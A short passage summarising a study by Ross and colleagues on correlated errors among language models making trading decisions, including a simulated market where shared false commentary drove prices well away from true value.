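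Ross and colleagues had seven models make trading decisions in 64 scenarios and found that these deviations were more correlated between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no reliable difference. The researchers then put language models into a simulated market for a single asset. With accurate information, adding more language models kept the price closer to the asset's true value. In another version, every model read the same false commentary each round, stating that the fair-value figure they had received was 25–30% too high. When language models made up the whole market, the average gap between the price and the true value reached five to seven times its baseline. The models had no harmful goal and no joint plan, but they made the same mistake at the same time. Ross and colleagues leave open whether similar failures would occur outside financial markets.
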